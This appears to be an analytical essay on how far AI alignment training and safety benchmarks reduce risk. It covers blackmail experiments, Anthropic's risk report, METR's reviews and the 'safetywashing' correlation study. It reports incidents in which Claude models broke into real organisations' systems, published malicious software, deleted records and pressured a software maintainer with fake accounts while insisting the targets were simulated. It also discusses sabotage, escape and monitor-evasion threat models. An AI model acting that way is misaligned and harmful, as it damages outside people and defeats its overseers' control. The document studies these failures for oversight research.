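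To illustrate how much a held-out audit can add, suppose half of all fixes would hold in the situations that matter and half are superficial. After training on near copies, both kinds pass the blackmail test, so a pass leaves the chance of a lasting fix at 50%. If lasting fixes pass a held-out audit 80% of the time and superficial ones 20%, a pass raises the chance to 80%. But if the model can often tell that it is being audited, so that superficial fixes pass 70% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 53%.

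Researchers who are more hopeful about alignment training can reply that there is now evidence of broad transfer. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people in conversation, and it stopped blackmailing them in a very different situation, when it worked as an agent with access to their email. Stories about kind AIs had a similar but smaller effect, and Anthropic has seen improvements on its wider audit since it began using these methods with Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that alignment training can teach a model more than how to pass the tests it has practised.

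Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Documents about bad behavior made a model less aligned in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI's documents and training differed from Anthropic's, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends on details nobody yet understands. Claude models have also attacked real people's systems since Anthropic changed its training.

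Even the successful cases are ambiguous. After training on advice, a model in the blackmail scenario listed five options, rejected blackmail, and wrote that an AI willing to do it was "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down". That response may reflect a settled commitment, or the model may only have learned to give answers that score well. The method Højmark and colleagues used on o3 is one way to find out. If a finished Claude model still refused to blackmail anyone after coming to believe that its grader rewarded blackmail and its developers opposed it, that would be much stronger evidence of commitment than another perfect score.

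## What outside reviewers credited for low risk in 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", although the company has no decisive test of its models' motives. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument and agreed with the rating, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards.

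### Anthropic's argument

The report lists eight ways a model that deliberately tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions could lead to a catastrophe. The model could sabotage safety research or hold back effort on it, plant flaws in code or in the training data of later models, escape from Anthropic's computers or run on them unnoticed, or interfere with other AI developers or with governments. Most of these would happen inside Anthropic, where customers would not see them, and the company thinks catastrophic harm from outside use is less likely.

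Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Eight claims support the conclusion that the total is low:

| Claim | What it mainly rests on |
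|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Behaviour seen so far |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Alignment training and tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Weaker evidence of the same kind, and limited capability |
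| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Safeguards |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3 | Safeguards |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Anthropic's judgement |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low | Difficulty and lack of motive |

Covert capabilities are those a model would need to deliberately undermine its overseers without leaving evidence. In Anthropic's tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising what they did. Much of the rest of Anthropic's case for low risk depends on this result, because the company treats the absence of any observed plot as evidence that there isn't one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the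 models did have these capabilities.

The risk depends heavily on capability, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a pervasive misalignment nobody has found, a 10% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.1%. If the model becomes capable enough to raise the chance that it could cause a catastrophe to 80%, the risk rises to 0.8%, although neither the training nor the safeguards got worse. If it also becomes good at hiding misalignment, a clean test record is weaker evidence that it is aligned, and the safeguards miss more. With a 10% chance of undetected misalignment and a 90% chance that the safeguards fail, the risk is 7.2%.

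Alignment training matters most for the third claim. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe, pervasive misalignment. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their misalignment was not subtle. The company also found no sign of severe, pervasive misalignment in its pre-release tests. It thinks a model is unlikely to behave well throughout training and then badly everywhere else, but it became less confident in this part of the argument after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

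Mowshowitz accepts the third claim for current models but finds several of the arguments weak. A model's ability to recognise tests undermines the evidence most when the model is dangerous, and a company that knows what it will measure tends to train towards it. Claude's review of the assessment, which Anthropic printed in the report, also raises the second concern. Mowshowitz rejects the sixth claim because the safeguards would probably also have missed any pervasive misalignment that had gone unnoticed. That objection seems right, though the claim was worded only as "somewhat likely".

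### From "very low" to "low"

The corresponding section of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, "Sabotage", began with expectations based on experience with earlier models and their training, then covered tests of alignment. The August version begins with the limits on covert capabilities, so the argument now relies more on what models can't do.

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" before the summer. METR (2026) agreed in its review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody knew then that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January. METR relied on the record after release, which the break-in did not change, but the episode shows that a clean record is weak evidence if nobody has searched the logs.

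In April Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but rated the model's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". If the company was right about both, risk rose even though alignment improved, presumably because the model was also much more capable.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August rating rose to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz writes that the first six claims would still have supported "very low" for the eight listed pathways, but that Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He adds that the eighth claim, as written, makes the overall risk at least "low". The incidents cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already described alignment risk as "low" in June, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and did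 not yet know about the incidents.

### METR's review

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low in July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

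These doubts explain why reviewers attribute the low risk mostly to the model's limited capability. If the tests might miss a dangerous model and the monitoring might miss what it does, the remaining reason to expect low risk is that the model probably could not carry out a catastrophe. Its capability is also easier to check than its motives, because many people try every day to get the best work out of Claude and notice when it fails. A model that concealed its abilities would make this evidence unreliable too, and Anthropic lists that among the limitations of its report.

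For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments without altering its conclusions. The published review is so critical that the veto does not seem to have softened it much. Still, letting the company block a review offers little protection if a later one has worse findings.

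METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This bears on the misalignment rating because a verdict based on limited capability no longer holds once models overcome those limits.

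Those limits were already changing in July. An internal Anthropic model, called Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects the company built it for internal work. Anthropic does not plan to sell it, so whatever risk it poses comes from use inside the company, where most of the eight pathways begin. The risk report acknowledges that Anthropic has strong incentives to make its models replace as much of its technical staff's work as possible.

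### The summer's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth case in August while collecting records for METR. In each case, testers had given Claude a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The filters that protect Anthropic's products were off, as is usual in such tests.

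| Model | What it did | How it regarded the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Insisted that everything was simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Thought it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised otherwise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
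| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic at first treated these incidents as closer to operational failures. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, it described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that instead attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

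The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record, edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could usually tell when a system was real, but was worse at it when recognising this would have meant stopping its work.

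In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases the model tried to stop. This roughly matches the risk report's second claim, which concerns known misalignment. Mowshowitz replies that the report's threat model is too narrow because it concentrates on deliberate sabotage, while most of the damage that summer, including at OpenAI, was a by-product of models pursuing something else.

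The incidents weaken the claims about testing and safeguards more. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The fifth claim depends on a misbehaving model needing many attempts and Anthropic noticing at least one. But Claude might have reached the internet in about 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic found the break-ins only when it went back to look after OpenAI's disclosure.

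Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records and found no other case as bad. This is more reassuring about how often such incidents have happened than about how the models are disposed to act. The incidents were rare mainly because the circumstances that led to them were rare. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

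The company also checked whether its current safeguards would have helped. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July, and new blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Another new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation was persuasive. The safeguards have improved, but at least one can fail for the same reason the model did.

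### The UK institute's replay

Another incident took place at the UK's AISI, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise with its safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", harsher than anything it had said about the other four incidents.

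AISI then replayed the scenario to find out what the model was responding to, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked separately about attacking, the model often said that doing so would be harmful.

Perhaps the model discounted the statement that the person was real, because its training and testing had included many simulations and a tester can easily write such a statement. Anthropic's own reruns, in which only unambiguous evidence stopped the attack, give this explanation some support. But it is not very comforting, because a system that requires proof that someone is real before leaving them alone is dangerous wherever proof is hard to get.

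The other explanation is that the model's moral judgement had little influence once it was working on a task. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, training a model to give ethical advice did change how it acted as an agent, but in AISI's replay the attacks continued even though the good advice was available. Either way, asking a model what it thinks of an action is a poor test of whether it will take that action, and a chatbot's customers mostly see polite, thoughtful answers.

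### Newer models

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often in Anthropic's rebuilt scenario, about 30% of the time instead of 80%. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But they more often said they were being tested, and in Anthropic's version they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

It is hard to know which way this biases the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently behaved better when it recognised a test of its ethics, and if the newer models are doing the same, their true rate of attack is above 30%. In a hacking exercise, however, recognising a simulation also removes a good reason to hold back, because no real person can be hurt. A model that attacks only when it is sure the target is simulated might never attack a real one. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the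 real world, which seems sensible.

There is better evidence that training helped with biased reasoning. The two newer models had the lowest rates of it on a test that Anthropic had held out, and adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it further. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the original problem. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that it had no authorisation. So alignment training probably affects this behaviour, but it is unclear how much of the effect would survive in a situation unlike any the company has thought of.

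### How much credit alignment training can take

METR judged how much risk there is, which is different from how much risk alignment training removes. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even perfect training has very little risk to remove. Suppose a model would pose a 0.2% risk without alignment training. The training could then reduce the risk by at most 0.2 percentage points, compared with up to 20 for a model that would pose a 20% risk. The low rating doesn't show that the training is useless, but it isn't evidence that the training works either, because the rating would probably have been low without it.

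Ordinary use of Fable 5 offers no better evidence of low risk, even though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything and the filters are on. Millions of satisfactory conversations show that the training made a good assistant, but if Anthropic is right, they would look the same whether or not the model was willing to attack strangers during a hard task.

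Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the incidents to improve safety. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) also argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents may supply some of that evidence. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

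## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

Scores on many safety benchmarks rise even when nobody trains for them, because more capable models do better on most tests. A company that builds a larger model can then report progress on safety without having worked on it. Cotra doubts alignment benchmarks for a different reason: training may teach a model to do well on them and little else.

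### Moving along the trend or shifting it

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a test for capability externalities. Researchers plot the safety scores of existing methods against general capability and draw the trend line. If a new method only moves a system along the line, it improves safety about as much as the added capability would have anyway. If it lifts the system above the line, it has made differential progress.

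Image recognition provides an example. Capability was measured by accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Anomaly detection means noticing that a picture is unlike the training data. It is usually scored as the chance that a system rates an anomalous picture as stranger than an ordinary one, so guessing gets 50%. Methods with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to detect anomalies better. But the trend line reached a detection score of only about 88% at perfect accuracy, so higher scores would require methods that improve detection at a given level of accuracy.

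The test amounts to a subtraction:

off-trend gain = change in safety score − slope of the trend × change in capability score

As an invented example, suppose a system has 76% accuracy and a detection score of 80%, and each extra point of accuracy usually comes with a third of a point of detection. A larger system with 82% accuracy and a detection score of 82% has an off-trend gain of zero, because its higher accuracy accounts for the two-point rise. A new detector that raises the score to 85% while accuracy stays at 76% has an off-trend gain of five points.

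Researchers' motives don't change the result. Training on huge amounts of unlabelled data was developed to make systems more capable, but it also improved several measures of robustness. Someone who sets out to improve safety can likewise end up raising safety scores only by raising general capability. Researchers can use the test to measure the balance between safety and capability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted them to improve.

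However, the test leaves out much of the product effect. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that a safer system is more likely to be deployed, which could bring catastrophe closer, but they thought this effect was very small compared with direct work on capability. A weapons filter doesn't raise a model's exam scores, so it passes the test even if its main effect is to let a company release a dangerous model. Identifying such cases requires criteria that don't depend on benchmarks.

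### How the safetywashing study worked

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) applied the same concern to safety benchmarks, measuring how closely scores on each one follow the models' general capability.

They began with a matrix of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

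Next they reduced each row to one number with principal component analysis. This method finds the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). Write zᵢⱼ for model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ for the benchmark's weight. Then

capability score of model i = Σ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

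Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They reversed some safety scores beforehand so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

An example with five invented models shows the whole procedure:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery |
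|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −2.12 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.35 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.35 | 60 | 65 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 2.12 | 75 | 40 |

The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and the maths scores a mean of 40, both with a standard deviation of 20. Model D's rescaled scores are therefore 0.5 and 0. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are always 0.707, so D's capability score is 0.707 × 0.5, or 0.35.

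If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

From weakest to strongest, the capability order is A, C, B, D, E, and the truthfulness order is A, B, C, D, E. Only B and C change places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For resisting flattery, Σd² is 36 and the correlation is −80%. Five models are far too few for a real study, because random rankings would give a correlation of at least 90%, positive or negative, about once in 12 tries.

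Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training, where they could estimate it, and usually got similar figures.

### The results in 2024

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
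| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
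| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

GPQA and QuALITY are listed as safety benchmarks because researchers used them in experiments on *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Ren and colleagues thought many of the resulting methods were ordinary ways of getting more answers right. By 2026 other safety researchers were using GPQA simply as a measure of capability.

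MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what RLHF trains for. Because people prefer smarter assistants, these scores rise with capability, and a company can call the rise an improvement in alignment. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as models became more capable, so a company could not have improved its sycophancy score just by building a bigger model. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in 2025.

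Whether robustness scores rise with general capability depends on the test. Scores on older language tests, which collect tricky questions or add typos and rewordings to ordinary ones, mostly followed capability, with correlations of 81.5% for ANLI and 65.5% for AdvGLUE. The ordinary questions behind AdvGLUE already had a correlation of 61.7%, so the typos and rewordings hardly changed what it measured. Resistance to jailbreaks tended to be lower in more capable models, with correlations of −31.4% for jailbreaks written by people, −42.8% for those written by another AI model and −28.4% for strings of text found by automatic search. In image recognition, the correlation was 97.9% for naturally confusing photographs and −41.8% for tiny calculated changes to the pixels.

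The strongest negative correlations were on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help an attacker, and a model counts as safer the fewer it gets right. The correlation between its safety score and capability was −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. This is the part of the study closest to catastrophic risk, and it undercuts the idea that more capable models are automatically safer. But a model can get a good WMDP score and still have the knowledge. When Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, put 1,000 of the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 666, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Refusing is safe behaviour, but a jailbreak might still extract the answers.

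About half of the safety benchmarks in the 2024 study correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues did not think companies were necessarily trying to mislead when they reported such scores. People tend to count a safety team's work as safety research whatever it achieves, and grant applicants describe their projects in terms that funders like. But companies also want to look responsible, especially under public pressure.

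### Two measures of calibration

Whether a benchmark's scores rise with general capability can depend as much on how answers are scored as on the questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. On the same exam questions, one common measure of calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy across language models, and another had a 95.5% correlation.

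The measure with the low correlation is the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The other, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer and p the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Then

Brier score = average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

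The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second is unrelated to calibration and shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where the first term is the calibration error. A second model assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. A company could therefore improve its Brier score by training a more knowledgeable model that is no better at expressing uncertainty.

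The Brier score is still reasonable for comparing two calibration techniques on the same model, where accuracy barely changes, but it causes problems when people use it to compare different models. Chat models also had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, which have had no instruction tuning. So the training that turns a model into a product may also make its confidence less trustworthy.

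### Objections to the correlation test

A correlation across models doesn't measure what a technique does to one model. Suppose a new training method raises model C's truthfulness in the invented example from 50 to 58 without changing its knowledge or maths scores. All eight points are differential progress by Hendrycks and Woodside's test. But the order of the models stays the same, so the correlation remains 90%. It would also remain 90% if the method added eight points to every model.

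Ren and colleagues knew that researchers can test a technique while holding the model constant, but doubted that they would keep doing so once a benchmark became popular. Early work on robustness used measures that controlled for capability, and later work gradually stopped using them. Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, as evidence of safety. The BBQ paper presents these questions as a point of comparison for the ambiguous ones, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. These are good reasons to distrust a company's comparison of its new model with its old one, but not to dismiss a controlled experiment that uses TruthfulQA.

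Safety scores may also correlate with capability because companies that can afford large training runs can also afford more safety training. The results for base models suggest this is not the main explanation, since the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

Test format also matters. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by an AI judge, tended to rank models alike, and that a shared format predicted this better than a shared concept did. Most of the 2024 study's capability benchmarks were multiple-choice, as were ETHICS and TruthfulQA, while the jailbreak tests used free answers. Format could therefore explain part of the difference in their correlations with capability, but not all of it, because MT-Bench uses free answers and still correlates closely with capability.

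A property that improves with capability may still matter for safety. A system that misunderstands instructions could do great damage, and one that understands them better is less likely to do so by accident. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that ordinary progress will leave alone or make worse, rather than on those it will fix. That is a sensible way to divide up work, but it depends on progress fixing the other problems soon enough and well enough. Even when benchmark scores have an 80% rank correlation with capability, the best model may still fail far too often.

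Some alignment researchers object that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its goals do, so alignment needs attention even if scores on today's alignment benchmarks rise with capability. Ren and colleagues reply that if this problem persists in stronger models, those benchmarks are not capturing it. Both points seem right, and together they are a reason to doubt the benchmarks but not the value of working on the problem.

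A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can be a sign of past success. Ren and colleagues think the best outcome is a training technique that makes safety improve as models grow. If every company adopted one, scores on the relevant benchmark would rise with capability, and someone who looked only at the correlation might conclude that the benchmark had never measured safety.

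They also stress that a low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test marked by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. On MACHIAVELLI, models' scores differed so little that the ranking may not mean much. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a worse problem in R-Judge, in which a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

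Ren and colleagues expected the correlations to change over time. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had absorbed more popular misconceptions, but the trend later reversed. Ren and colleagues thought the same might happen with sycophancy. They left out interpretability and several other areas because those areas lacked established benchmarks. They criticized benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores, not tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

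### Newer models

The 2024 study had no direct test of lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built one that measures honesty separately from knowledge. They pressure a model to make a false claim, for instance in a press statement, then ask it neutrally about the same fact several times to establish what it "believes". The model counts as lying if its statement contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true.

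Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The negative correlation may exaggerate the decline in honesty, because a model with no consistent belief about a question cannot be counted as lying about it, which probably raises weaker models' honesty scores. Still, these results show no sign that more compute alone improves honesty.

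Desai and colleagues ran the broadest later check, testing 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and keeping the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated with capability, positively or negatively, slightly more strongly than benchmarks of other safety concepts did. The average difference in correlation strength was only 0.04, but it had the same sign for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests (a correlation of −42%), which is a tradeoff in behaviour rather than a difference in general ability.

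They also found that benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked models quite differently, perhaps because words like "bias" cover several things. A gain on one benchmark may therefore not extend to others of the same kind, as happened when Claude searched for ways to resist prompt injection.

Companies have kept reporting safety scores that rise with general capability. The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Among the benchmarks Desai and colleagues checked, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported for the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bias is far less serious than catastrophe, but a company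 could also misread a test of dangerous behaviour by mistaking better reasoning for safer behaviour.

### Agents

An agent may show a low rate of harm only because it could not finish the task. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out, counts a failed attempt as safe. In Wang and colleagues' tests of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score on AgentHarm, though it was one of the weakest models.

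*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safety from capability in agents that operate a phone. Across eight models, general skill had a correlation of 0.91 with producing an action relevant to the situation, but only 0.24 with choosing the safe action once a model had produced a relevant one. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but when they did something relevant at a risky moment, Opus 4.6 chose safely 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%.

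Planning for robots shows the opposite distortion, in which skill passes for safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) breaks the safety rate down roughly as

safe plans = plans that can be carried out × share of plans built to avoid danger

From Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-405B, the share of plans that worked rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, and the share of working plans that were safe rose from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two shares gives safety rates of about 0.2% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. If the second share had stayed at 41.4%, the larger model's safety rate would still have been about 22%. About four-fifths of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from writing plans that worked.

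Other tests of agents also found little connection between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety in agentic tests and their standing in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) offers agents tools that are traps. GPT-4.1 chose the traps more often than the newer GPT-5.2, but more capable models were not reliably better at avoiding them.

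Such figures are unreliable because they come from small samples. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent tradeoff between AgentHarm scores and how often a model recognises harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They also compared capability, measured by GPQA and a broad knowledge test called MMLU, with how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios like Anthropic's. More capable models behaved worse in a sample of 21, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation was only −0.16 in a sample of 40. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate tendency for more capable models to behave worse.

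The correlation between safety and general capability also depends on which models are compared. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 400 requests for advice from people with few options, such as refugees without papers. An AI judge rated how safe the advice was to follow, separately from an overall score for understanding, practicality, tone and honesty. Iranmanesh and colleagues emphasise that safety lags behind. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall, by 3.99 to 3.44 out of 5, but its advice was slightly less safe. Yet in their published scores, the rank correlation between the overall score and safety is about 87% across all 15 models. It is only about 15% among the eight models with the best overall scores. Most of the correlation comes from the weakest models, which give advice that is both poor and dangerous.

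The 2024 study tested a similarly wide range of models, from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. Its high correlations are good evidence that very weak models do badly on those tests, but weaker evidence about whether the next leading model will be safer than the last, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

Among models of similar capability, safety scores seem to depend a lot on the developer. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues attributed to the developer roughly a third of the remaining variation in models' blackmail and leaking ranks, and more than half of it for resistance to jailbreaks. They had only a few models from each developer and could not establish the cause, but differences in training are an obvious candidate. A safety score that separates equally capable models at least measures something a developer could change.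 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a public dashboard that ranks models on risky behaviour separately from capability. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the capability rankings, while Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and first on safety.

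## Criteria for telling product improvement from risk reduction

Several people have proposed criteria that don't depend on benchmark scores: which failures a technique targets, whether a company would pay for it anyway, whether it would still work on much stronger systems, and how exactly it would prevent a disaster.

### Worst cases and cognition

In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that research can rarely be sorted into alignment and capabilities by whether it makes AI more aligned or more capable, because big discoveries tend to be useful in unexpected places. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, found laws that govern every object on Earth. In AI, critic models that help people supervise other models can catch misbehaviour, but they have also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and cleaner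 data makes a more capable model. A method for extracting knowledge from a model might expose a lie, but it might also extract knowledge about proteins from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting their shapes.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will regard most existing alignment research as useless or harmful, while Christiano defends RLHF. Much machine learning work fits neither category because it improves one narrow application, such as reading X-rays, and is unlikely to carry over to anything else.

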